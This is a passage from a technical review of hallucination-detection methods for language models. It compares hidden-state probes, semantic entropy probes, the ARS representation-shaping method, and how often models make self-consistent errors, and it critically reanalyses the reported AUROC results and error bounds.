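The best support for the claim that motivates the system comes from two baselines. HaloScope, which uses hidden states, did better than V-STaR, which checks written solutions, on factual questions but worse on maths. However, these two methods differ in much more than the signal they use.

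HaloScope starts with a large collection of unlabelled answers. It takes one hidden-state vector $f_i$ per answer, subtracts the average of all the vectors, and finds the directions in which they vary most. In the simplest version, with a single direction $v_1$ of length 1, each answer gets the score

$$\zeta_i = (f_i^\top v_1)^2$$

HaloScope provisionally labels high-scoring answers as hallucinations and the rest as truthful, then trains a small classifier on these labels. For example, if $v_1$ is (1, 0), an answer at (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.25 and one at (3, 1) scores 9, so the second is more likely to be labeled a hallucination.

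The score is based on the assumption that most answers are true and lie near the centre, while hallucinations are unusual and lie further out. An early model such as LLaMA-2-7B probably gets many GSM8K problems wrong, and common mistakes may not look unusual. HaloScope could therefore do badly on maths even if the hidden states contain good evidence of faulty logic.

V-STaR has the opposite advantage. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, designed it to choose the best of many solutions to a maths or coding problem. Over three rounds, they sample 16 solutions per problem each time and label them by their final answers or by running the code. They use the correct solutions to improve the model that writes them, and train a separate verifier $V$ on pairs of a correct solution $y^+$ and an incorrect one $y^-$ for the same problem $x$:

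$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{V(y\mid x)}{G(y\mid x)}$$

Here $G$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ controls how close the verifier stays to $G$. As with PAIR, this training doesn't make scores comparable between problems.

At test time, Hosseini and colleagues rank solutions by $V(y \mid x)$, the probability of the text under the verifier. This works reasonably well when the candidates answer the same problem, but scores are hard to compare across problems because total probability falls with length. At an average probability of 0.9 per token, a 20-token solution has a total probability of 0.12 and a 100-token solution has 0.00003. A detector that used this score unchanged would rate long answers as high-risk just because they are long.

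V-STaR's training data also consist of maths and code. Its weaker results on trivia may only mean that a verifier trained on calculations lacks the facts, and they are weak evidence about other ways of checking a chain. In the tests of RACE by Wang, Su and colleagues, the contradiction score between shortened chains did about as well on HotpotQA as SINdex applied to the answers. Checking written reasoning can therefore be useful on factual questions, at least when there are several chains to compare.

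A third baseline, SAPLMA, doesn't fit the crossover. It is an ordinary probe trained on labelled hidden states, and it scored close to 60 on GSM8K and on both factual datasets. If hidden states were good for facts and poor for logic, it should have done much better on the factual datasets.

### A broader test of probes on maths

The benchmark by Li and colleagues leaves out the combined detector, but it allows a better test of the claim about probes, since every method gets the same answers and labels. These are average AUROC values on question answering, followed by maths:

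| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 60.57 / 63.95 | 60.89 / 64.35 | 59.23 / 68.68 | 56.64 / 69.86 |
| SAPLMA | 81.03 / 83.32 | 76.04 / 76.47 | 80.88 / 75.49 | 73.98 / 77.18 |
| MIND | 77.52 / 84.08 | 78.40 / 79.00 | 75.40 / 73.59 | 78.31 / 79.37 |
| Average of all eight white-box methods | 70.04 / 74.10 | 66.43 / 67.80 | 66.53 / 68.40 | 66.83 / 72.66 |

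Probes don't generally fail at maths. HaloScope did better on maths with all four models, and SAPLMA did with three of them. Across all eight white-box methods, the maths score was higher in 22 of the 32 combinations of method and model.

A narrower version of the claim might still hold. The maths prompts in this benchmark ask for a chain of thought, and most methods average hidden states over the whole response, so they can pick up signs of trouble during the calculation. A probe on a direct answer of one number has much less information to use. The benchmark also uses newer models and grade-school problems, so a probe could still miss errors in harder reasoning.

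SAPLMA's scores are another reason to doubt the combined detector's gains. The probe scored near 60 in the tests by Song and colleagues but between 74 and 83 here, after training on part of each dataset. Different models and labels explain some of this difference. Still, a carefully trained probe on the same hidden states is the obvious baseline for a detector that learns from labels, and a weak probe makes the detector's extra components look more useful than they are.

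### Joining scores instead of vectors

Some later detectors avoid the alignment problem by giving each signal its own detector and combining the resulting scores. Two risk scores can go into a simple weighted average even if the vectors behind them have nothing in common:

$$s = w\,s_1 + (1-w)\,s_2$$

*EnsemHalDet* (2026) uses this general approach for models that take images and text. It trains a separate detector for the hidden states of each layer and for each attention head, then combines their outputs. Each detector can use its own directions, so the method does not require knowing whether a direction in layer 8 means the same as one in layer 20.

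Combining scores can miss a conflict between the signals. Suppose one detector assigns a risk of 0.2 to the direct answer of 40 miles, and another assigns a risk of 0.2 to the chain that ends in 25 miles. The average is 0.2, although the two answers can't both be right. Finding this conflict requires comparing the answers themselves, which is the best argument for joining the signals earlier, as Song and colleagues try to do.

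*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows another difficulty. It trains a probe on the hidden states of an observer, a separate model that reads the finished text, and blends the probe with another detector. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of hallucinations found). At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 was 0.763 and the other detector's was 0.792. For two models that hallucinated in only about 10 percent of cases, F1 fell to about 0.40 for the probe and to between 0.56 and 0.58 for the blend.

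F1 falls when hallucinations are rarer, even if the detector is just as good. Suppose it finds 80 percent of false answers and wrongly flags 15 percent of true ones. Among 1,000 answers, half of them false, it raises 400 correct alarms and 75 false ones, for an F1 of 0.82. If only 100 answers are false, it raises 80 correct alarms and 135 false ones, and F1 drops to 0.51. AUROC would be the same in both cases. The AUROC values for the combined detector therefore don't show how often it would raise a false alarm in ordinary use.

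The blend's higher F1 is a gain over the probe, so it also doesn't show that the hidden states improved on the other detector. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes more generally that strong results from a combination don't show that its hidden states add value.

Simple combinations of signals can help even without hidden states. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) tests 23 configurations across five model families and four areas of reasoning. Adding the agreement rate across samples to measures of token uncertainty gave a consistent gain. The paper also divides reasoning failures into two kinds, "committed" and "persistent", according to how token probabilities behave along the chain. Where committed failures were typical, a detector could skip repeated sampling for the 30 percent of inputs with the highest confidence without missing more failures. A gate could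 learn a similar rule, using each signal only where it seems to help, but this rule is explicit, so a person can check it.

In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu present IRIS, a method that prompts a model to verify a statement carefully and uses the model's internal representations from that process. The reasoning and the vectors come from the same run, so IRIS avoids matching separate texts and vectors, and there is no second encoder whose directions might differ. However, if a model assigns high probability to the false claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada, it may confirm the mistake when it checks, and its hidden states may then look much like those for a true statement.

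## Training hidden states to reflect answer agreement

Detectors based on sampling generate several answers to every question they check. An approach that takes less computation is to sample repeatedly only on a set of training questions, and train a small model to predict from a single generation how much the answers would vary. Later questions then need just one generation.

### Semantic entropy probes

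Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over different meanings. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one greedy answer. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They chose the cut-off that keeps the entropies in each group closest to that group's average. With entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 1.8, it falls between 0.5 and 1.6. The probe learns to predict the label from the saved hidden state, so training it requires no reference answers.

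On four question-answering datasets, the probes predicted these labels with an AUROC of roughly 70 to 95. They may have done this partly by recognising the type of question. BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, has many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that this explains Llama-2-7B's very high scores on it. More convincingly, when they added a passage that gives the answer to each TriviaQA question, the model's average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, although its training data contained no such passages.

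These probes detected wrong answers about as well as ordinary probes trained on correctness labels when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. On a dataset left out of training, they did better by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe. According to Kossen and colleagues, one possible reason these probes did better on the left-out dataset is that a probe trained on correctness can learn which topics the model answers well, which doesn't carry over to other datasets.

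The probes can also use the hidden state at the question's last token, before the model has written anything. This avoids generating even one answer, but the hidden state is the same whatever answer follows, so the probe can only identify risky questions. Like semantic entropy, it also misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample.

### How ARS produces its training pairs

The answers in that study were at most a sentence long, with no chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues designed Answer-agreement Representation Shaping (ARS) for reasoning models. It adds noise to a hidden state instead of sampling repeatedly.

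The model first writes a reasoning path for a training question by greedy decoding. ARS takes the hidden state $h$ at the trace boundary, the last token of the reasoning, and adds random noise to it:

$$\tilde h = h + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The model then continues from $\tilde h$ and writes an alternative answer. ARS repeats this six times per question, with noise level $\sigma = 1.75$. The same model judges whether each alternative answer means the same as the original, so this stage needs no correctness labels either.

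In one printed example, Qwen3-8B answers a question about where Barack Obama was born. At noise levels from 1.00 to 1.75, every alternative answer names the United States. At 2.50, the answer is in Chinese but still names the United States. ARS is based on the idea that noise should change a hallucinated answer more easily than a true one.

By the printed formulas, the noise has a narrower effect than the description suggests, because $h$ goes straight into the output matrix. If $w_v$ is the row of that matrix for token $v$, the noise changes the token's score from $z_v$ to

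$$\tilde z_v = z_v + w_v^\top \delta$$

Later tokens don't use this vector, so under greedy decoding an alternative answer can differ from the original only because its first token differs. The examples fit this reading, such as the answer about Obama at a noise level of 1.05, which opens with "The next part of the answer would be" and then continues normally. ARS is therefore close to sampling one token at random and decoding the rest greedily, unless the code adds the noise one layer earlier, where it can also affect later tokens.

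### The loss

ARS represents each answer by the hidden state of its last token, and trains a matrix that maps this vector to a shorter one of 512 numbers. The language model itself doesn't change. Let $s^+$ be the cosine similarity, after mapping, between the original answer and one agreeing answer, and let $s_k^-$ be its similarity to the $k$-th disagreeing answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{s^+}{\tau} + \log\left(e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k^-/\tau}\right)$$

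where $\tau$ is a temperature, unrelated to the one used for sampling. Suppose the agreeing answer has a similarity of 0.8, a single disagreeing answer has 0.6, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.13. If both similarities were equal it would be 0.69, and if they were swapped it would be 2.13. Training therefore pulls agreeing answers towards the original and pushes disagreeing ones away.

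If all six alternatives agree with the original, the sum over disagreeing answers is empty and the loss is zero. A question with a completely stable answer therefore has no influence on the matrix, whether the answer is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that batch size, the number of examples per training update, has an effect because larger batches supply more negative examples. This doesn't fit the formula, since it would be true only if disagreeing answers could come from other questions. In that case, the matrix might also learn to tell questions apart.

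Once trained, ARS transforms the vector of a single answer's last token and passes the result to an ordinary detector. Training took 649 seconds on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B. Scoring the test answers took 0.02 seconds, compared with 1,032 seconds for semantic entropy.

### Why the noise goes in at the trace boundary

Zhang and colleagues tried adding noise at several positions on TruthfulQA, and detection was best at the boundary between the reasoning and the answer, where the reasoning is complete but the answer is not yet written. Noise early in the reasoning can change everything that follows, so a new answer may reflect a completely different argument, and too few answers agreed. Noise within the answer produced too little variety, because the words already written limit what can follow.

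They also compared noise with three ways of editing the written reasoning before the model answers again. These are the AUROC values on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B:

| How ARS obtains alternative answers | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 66.85 | 78.66 |
| Deleting tokens from the reasoning | 75.25 | 73.43 |
| Masking tokens in the reasoning | 75.50 | 79.19 |
| "Paraphrasing" the reasoning | 50.47 | 49.35 |
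| Noise at the trace boundary | 86.64 | 83.66 |

The third method's prompt asks the model to write a subtly misleading version of the text with two or three plausible false or irrelevant statements. The false information can often be expected to change the answer, so the experiment doesn't test harmless paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless take the method's failure as a sign that simple rewording dilutes the signal. The scores are also suspiciously low. CCS reached an AUROC of 68.36 with a random matrix in place of the trained one, so training on the misleading texts seems to have removed information that a random matrix keeps.

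### Results and sensitivity to settings

Shaping raised the AUROC of both detectors in every combination of model and dataset:

| Model and dataset | CCS, unshaped | CCS, shaped | Probe, unshaped | Probe, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 66.85 | 86.64 | 78.66 | 83.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 59.24 | 88.54 | 86.64 | 91.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 57.98 | 90.37 | 77.88 | 89.88 |
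| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 55.64 | 78.66 | 67.03 | 78.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, TruthfulQA | 59.62 | 80.89 | 69.40 | 76.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, TriviaQA | 63.99 | 88.86 | 48.83 | 87.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 53.30 | 74.72 | 72.62 | 77.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 54.44 | 86.38 | 68.92 | 79.95 |

With the supervised probe, ARS also beat TSV, the detector trained with labels, on two 14-billion-parameter models. On TruthfulQA, ARS scored 77.47 to TSV's 73.41 with Qwen3-14B, and 78.52 to 76.92 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On MATH-500, it led by 4 to 8 points.

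The gains for the supervised probe can't come from new information. A linear probe with weights $w$ on the mapped vector $Wu$ computes

$$w^\top (W u) = (W^\top w)^\top u$$

which is just another linear probe on the original vector $u$. The same is true of the small network that Zhang and colleagues used, because its first layer can absorb the matrix. On TriviaQA with the DeepSeek model, the unshaped probe scored at chance and the shaped one 87.45, so the signal must have been in the original hidden states and the probe's training failed to find it. Shaping may help by discarding directions that are irrelevant to the answer, especially on TruthfulQA, which leaves only about 500 questions for training. A more carefully trained ordinary probe might achieve much of the same gain.

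Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) also beats the supervised probe on shaped vectors in six of the eight rows, which is odd for a method meant to work without labels. The original CCS looks for a direction in which a claim and its opposite get opposite scores. Zhang and colleagues instead train it on pairs of a "positive" and a "negative" vector, and compute the AUROC from the differences between the vectors in each test pair, taken in both orders. They don't define "positive". If it means a true answer, this version does use labels, and its test is easier than judging one answer at a time. If the scores for true and false answers were normally distributed with equal variance, an ordinary AUROC of 78 would become 86 on such a test. The unshaped CCS scores would have the same advantage, so shaping could still be improving them, but the comparison with other detectors would be unfair.

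The results depend heavily on the training settings. These are the AUROC values for different temperatures in the loss, again on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B:

| Temperature $\tau$ | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.45 | 75.37 |
| 0.1 | 86.64 | 73.62 |
| 0.5 | 63.97 | 83.66 |
| 1.0 | 66.68 | 73.01 |
| 2.0 | 67.35 | 75.41 |
| 3.0 | 54.27 | 78.97 |

No single temperature gives both of the main results. At the best setting for CCS, the probe does 5 points worse with shaping than without it. Shaping makes the probe worse at four of the six temperatures.

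Zhang and colleagues say they chose the settings on 100 validation questions. Yet for all four detectors, the reported result is the best value in each of the tables for temperature, batch size and training time. Settings chosen on separate questions would normally miss the best test result sometimes, so the test results may have influenced the choice. A second random split of TruthfulQA gave 87.72 for CCS and 83.65 for the probe, which is reassuring if they kept the same settings.

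A shaping matrix trained on one dataset may add little when applied to another. A matrix trained on GSM8K and applied to TriviaQA gave an AUROC of 87.80, compared with 91.62 for a matrix trained on TriviaQA itself and 86.64 for the probe without any shaping. If the probe in the transfer test learned from TriviaQA labels, the GSM8K matrix added only about one point.

ARS also treats the reasoning as a single block, including the useless steps. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar map on individual steps, using the attention from the answer's last token to each step. On competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B's attention to informative steps was about three times its attention to irrelevant ones and twice its attention to repetitive ones. The map learns to separate high-attention steps from low-attention ones, and a filter then removes the outliers before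 the rest are passed to a detector. The best result on TruthfulQA was 87.32, less than a point above the figure for ARS. This difference isn't meaningful, because semantic entropy scored 54.35 in this study and 65.60 in the one by Zhang and colleagues, with the same model and dataset.

### What the error bound guarantees

Zhang and colleagues support ARS with a bound on the detector's error rate. It starts from the stability score $\alpha$, the probability that an answer keeps its meaning when noise is added at the boundary. The bound is

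$$\Pr(\text{wrong verdict}) \;\le\; e_\alpha + B\,(1-\eta) + \epsilon_{\text{probe}}$$

The first term, $e_\alpha$, is the lowest error rate that any threshold on $\alpha$ could achieve. In the second term, $\eta$ is the probability that an agreeing answer lies closer to the original than a disagreeing one does, which is what the loss encourages. The constant $B$ is larger if many answers have a stability near the threshold. The last term, $\epsilon_{\text{probe}}$, accounts for the probe's failure to learn the right rule. If $e_\alpha = 0.10$, $B = 2$, $\eta = 0.90$ and $\epsilon_{\text{probe}} = 0.05$, the bound is 0.35, which is too high to be very useful.

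The first term limits what the guarantee can cover. Suppose 8 of 100 answers are wrong but perfectly stable, like most of the right ones. Any threshold that accepts the right answers also accepts these eight, so better shaping can't bring the bound below 8 percent. A supervised probe could still catch some of them, because its labels are based on whether answers are correct and the hidden states may contain other clues, but the theory gives no reason to expect this.

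The second term has a deeper problem because it relies on a claim that good separation makes an answer's stability predictable from its vector alone. The loss only arranges the alternatives around each answer and doesn't require stable and unstable answers to lie in different places. Suppose answers to two questions have the same mapped vector, but one survives 90 percent of the noise and the other 10 percent. The alternatives could be perfectly separated in both cases, so $\eta$ would be 1 and the claim would imply an exact prediction. Yet any single prediction for that vector is wrong by at least 0.4 on average. The proof fails here because the predictor it constructs already uses the true agreement labels. If every answer has its own distinct vector, a lookup table can satisfy the claim however poor the separation is, and the real difficulty is then in $\epsilon_{\text{probe}}$.

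### Checking the 80.7 percent

To show that $e_\alpha$ can be small, Zhang and colleagues used stability directly as a detector for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, and its verdicts were right 80.7 percent of the time. They don't report how often the model answered correctly, which is the accuracy a detector would get by always predicting "correct".

Other measurements of that share are well above 80.7 percent. *SAT* (2026) reports 95.8 percent for Qwen3-8B with a chain of thought, and *SwiReasoning* (2025) reports 95.68 percent with greedy decoding. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports lower figures, 89.31 and 91.13 percent in thinking mode, but even these would make the constant prediction more accurate than the stability score.

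Zhang and colleagues used GSM8K's training problems, and their prompt or a length limit could have lowered the model's accuracy. But the definition of $e_\alpha$ allows a threshold of zero, which accepts every answer, so the best threshold can't do worse than always predicting "correct". Either they didn't use the best threshold, or the model got at most 80.7 percent of the problems right. If they didn't use the best threshold, the figure doesn't measure $e_\alpha$. If they did, we would need the model's accuracy to tell how much stability adds. An AUROC for the stability score would have been more informative.

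The model's accuracy also affects the MATH-500 results. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 97.4 percent accuracy for Qwen3-8B on this dataset in thinking mode. At that rate, only about three of the 125 test answers would be wrong, so the random error of an AUROC would exceed 10 points. The scores do vary widely between the two random splits, with the unshaped probe falling from 67.03 to 57.71 and TSV rising from 63.12 to 71.40.

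### Noise in a hidden state and fresh sampling

Noise at the trace boundary and fresh samples vary different things. The probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over all the reasoning $r$ it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Sampling new responses varies both the reasoning and the answer, so it estimates the left-hand side. ARS keeps one piece of reasoning fixed and tests only how stable the answer is, which corresponds to the last factor.

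Suppose half of a model's paths for the bike-trip question conclude that the stops are 25 miles apart and the other half conclude 40. If each path states its conclusion before the final answer begins, the model will usually repeat that conclusion even with some noise. Every path then has a stability near 1, although the vote share is only 0.5. This is probably common, since Welch and colleagues found that the reasoning usually settles on an answer before the final answer begins. Noise is more useful when the reasoning ends undecided, for instance after weighing 25 against 40 without choosing. It can then show that a particular path supports its answer only weakly, whereas a vote share gives the same score to all paths with the same answer.

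Zhang and colleagues didn't train ARS on agreement between freshly sampled paths. Doing so would test whether a single hidden state can also reflect disagreement between different lines of reasoning. Training would take longer, because the model would have to write six complete chains per question instead of six answers, but the amount of computation at test time would stay the same. This training still wouldn't expose self-consistent errors.

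## Which errors these signals miss and what each adds to the others

Agreement scores can't catch self-consistent errors, so it matters how common these errors are and whether hidden states can still expose them.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent errors on short questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. For each question, they took one greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer counts as self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same, according to an NLI model that compares every pair. Otherwise it counts as inconsistent.

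Fifteen matching samples don't prove that the model never answers differently. If it gives the same wrong answer 95 percent of the time, all 15 samples will repeat that answer in 46 percent of cases. A higher temperature would also turn some self-consistent errors into inconsistent ones. Conversely, one misclassification by the NLI model is enough to remove an error from the self-consistent group.

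The researchers compared nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The fixed temperature could partly explain this if larger models repeat themselves more at the same setting. Wrong reference answers could also contribute, because a model that knows the right answer would be marked wrong every time, whatever its size. They probably don't explain most of the self-consistent errors, though, because different models would then share most of them, and Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

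Agreement scores detect errors less well as the share of self-consistent errors grows. If each kind of error is compared with the same set of correct answers, a detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. With Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 46 on self-consistent errors and 88 on inconsistent ones. Its overall AUROC would be about 78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent, and about 57 if three quarters were.

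### How far other detectors drop

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each dataset, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. Both had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones. These are the ranges over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both datasets:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors (AUROC) | Inconsistent errors (AUROC) | Drop (points) |
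|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 36–54 | 82–92 | 33–47 |
| Token probabilities | 46–63 | 65–86 | 15–23 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 53–75 | 67–85 | 9–15 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 69–79 | 86–92 | 8–18 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 75–86 | 86–96 | 6–14 |

Semantic entropy does so poorly on the first set because the researchers chose only wrong answers on which all the samples agree. Entropy computed from counts is zero for these answers, so it can at best tie them with correct ones. If 90 percent of the correct answers also have perfect agreement, the AUROC is 45. The few values above 50 probably come from details such as the use of token probabilities.

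Probes on hidden states still separate many self-consistent errors from correct answers, even when trained on a different dataset. Their drop in performance on these errors fits the idea that probes partly detect uncertainty, as semantic entropy probes do by design. Some of their remaining performance may come from recognising difficult questions. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question can't rule this out, because the model gives only one answer to each of these questions.

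### Reading the answer with a second model

Because different models often make different self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues also gave the question and answer to a second model, the verifier. They trained one probe on the original model's hidden states and another on the verifier's, then took a weighted average of the probes' scores, choosing the weight on validation data.

When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, using the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 1 to 8 points, with an average gain of 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 on inconsistent errors. The researchers also tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, again counting only self-consistent errors. The original model's probe scored 82.50.

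| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone (AUROC) | Both probes (AUROC) | Weight on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.29 | 83.57 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.25 | 84.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.40 | 87.94 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.89 | 86.89 | 1.00 |

The two small verifiers seem to complement the original model, because each is slightly worse than the original probe, but combining it with that probe beats using either alone. With the large verifiers, nearly all of the gain comes from the verifier itself. The best weighting for Qwen2.5-72B gives the original hidden states zero weight. A larger model may know more of the answers, in which case asking it the same question and comparing its answer might work just as well. The main comparison doesn't include this simpler method.

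### When the majority is wrong

A wrong answer can win a vote without appearing in every sample. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Compared with taking a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B.

Suppose a model chooses the correct option in 30 percent of samples and one wrong option in 50 percent. Voting over 64 samples then lowers accuracy from 30 percent to only about 3 percent. If the two percentages were swapped, voting would raise accuracy from 50 to about 97 percent. Voting therefore hurts on any question where the correct answer appears sometimes but isn't the most common, and weak models have many such questions.

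Voting slightly improved both models overall, although the title is easy to misread as saying otherwise. Accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the rest.

The results are worse for hallucination detection. On the 59 questions where at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the leading answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama, it was right on 28.6 percent of 35 such questions, barely better than guessing among four options. Bahuguna points out that Llama's accuracy was slightly higher, at 30.4 percent, when agreement was lowest. With so few questions, that difference could easily be chance.

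Token probabilities didn't identify the better samples either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the leading answer, the model still typically assigned its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next-best option. This fits Welch and colleagues' finding that the reasoning usually determines the answer before the final answer begins.

Agreement works much better for stronger models on the same questions. *How Language Models Fail* sampled 15 responses from each of Gemma4-31B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. It measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance equals the share of wrong answers. Agreement scored about 0.78, while token uncertainty from one response scored about 0.42. For Gemma, which got 43 questions wrong, chance would be about 0.22.

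Adding token uncertainty to agreement raised the score by 0.026 for Gemma, 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.045 for Qwen3.5-122B. With only 198 questions, none of these gains is clearly different from zero. The gains also don't fit the paper's explanation very well. Gemma is the paper's example of a model that commits early to a wrong path and repeats it, so token uncertainty should have helped Gemma most, but it helped Gemma least.

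Frontier models also repeat their mistakes. Bahuguna cites a 2026 paper by Zhang and others, separate from the one on ARS, that tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60 percent of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 when the researchers reworded the question. The two models shared these consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A second model can help, but its agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two models erred independently.

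### Adding hidden states to everything else

Hidden states can be a good signal without telling a detector anything that it couldn't learn from the text, the token probabilities and the samples. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* measures what they add to a detector that already uses all three. Its baseline has five blocks of information:

- the answer itself, such as the chosen letter
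- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities, agreement between samples and, in one of the two tasks, the model's stated confidence
- the prompt

The researchers trained a logistic regression on each block, then trained another to combine the five resulting scores. The extended detector adds a sixth score from a probe on the hidden states, taken from a layer 70 percent of the way through the model. The gain is

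$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(\text{five blocks} + \text{hidden states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{five blocks})$$

Both tasks are about cybersecurity. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and gives its identifier from a public catalogue. In the multiple-choice task, it picks one of four answers. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 8,700 recall answers and 1,750 multiple-choice answers per model. The last column shows the gain as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score of 100:

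| Model and task | Five blocks (AUROC) | Hidden states alone (AUROC) | Both (AUROC) | Gain (points) | Share of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 98.89 | 94.38 | 99.05 | 0.16 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 97.12 | 91.48 | 97.52 | 0.40 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 81.98 | 82.92 | 84.87 | 2.89 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.65 | 79.16 | 80.61 | 5.96 | 24% |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in the baseline | 76.89 | 79.16 | 80.75 | 3.87 | 17% |

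All five gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The gains on recall are tiny because the baseline is almost perfect, which the labelling partly explains. An answer counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist in the catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as correct. A detector can therefore do well by learning which identifiers are real, and the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 98.26 for Qwen.

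The last two rows show how an incomplete baseline can make hidden states look more useful. Llama usually explained its choice, but the original baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Adding the full response cut the gain from hidden states from 5.96 to 3.87 points. Qwen usually gave just a letter, so its gain barely changed, from 2.89 to 2.77. When the researchers instead removed the block with token probabilities and agreement, the gain from hidden states grew but the combined detector got worse. Hidden states and these signals therefore overlap.

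The gain also depends on how the hidden states are read. On multiple choice with Qwen, logistic regression gave a gain of 2.89 points, while a small neural network gave only 0.45, which could be due to chance. On recall, the researchers turned each identifier into a separate statement that it exists in the catalogue, ran the model on that statement and used the hidden states from that run. This raised the probe's AUROC from 94.38 to 97.80 and the gain over the baseline from 0.16 to 0.43 points.

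These results provide little evidence about long reasoning, because the answers were short and the hidden states came from the identifier or the answer letter. A long chain of thought would give the text-based part of the baseline much more text to use, which could shrink the gain. It would also provide thousands of hidden states from intermediate steps, which could increase it. To find out, researchers would have to include a measure of contradictions between written chains, such as RACE's score, in the baseline and then add hidden states from the same chains.

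### A test where hidden states made detection worse

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes a detector meant to identify individual hallucinated words. The test used RAGTruth, a set of responses that models wrote from source documents. About 5.6 percent of the words in these responses conflict with the source or lack support in it. The detector computes 33 numbers for each word, including whether the word appears in the source, whether an NLI model classifies the sentence as supported by the source, and how unlikely the word is under a small outside model. A recurrent network then processes these numbers in both directions along the response.

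Itkin compared this detector with hidden states from four layers of the model that wrote the response:

| Input to the recurrent network | LLaMA-2-7B (AUROC) | Mistral-7B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 63.7 | 63.1 |
| 33 features | 77.0 | 83.3 |
| Both | 74.8 | 79.3 |

Hidden states lowered the AUROC by 2.2 and 4.0 points. To check whether the useful signal was in a layer that hadn't been used, Itkin tested all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B on 450 examples. Even the best layer, chosen using the test results, scored only 59.0, and a learned mixture of all the layers scored 56.2. The 33 features scored 74.7 on the same examples.

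This makes a poor choice of layer an unlikely explanation, but the problem could still be how the network reads the hidden states. It received 16,384 numbers from them alongside the 33 features, so it had many more chances to learn accidental patterns. The cybersecurity study limited this problem by reducing the hidden states to a single score before combining them with anything else. A failed classifier can't establish Itkin's conclusion that the model doesn't "know" it is hallucinating.

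The task in RAGTruth also suits text-based methods, because a hallucination there is a claim that a source document contradicts or doesn't support. An NLI model can compare the response directly with that document, whereas a trivia question doesn't come with one.

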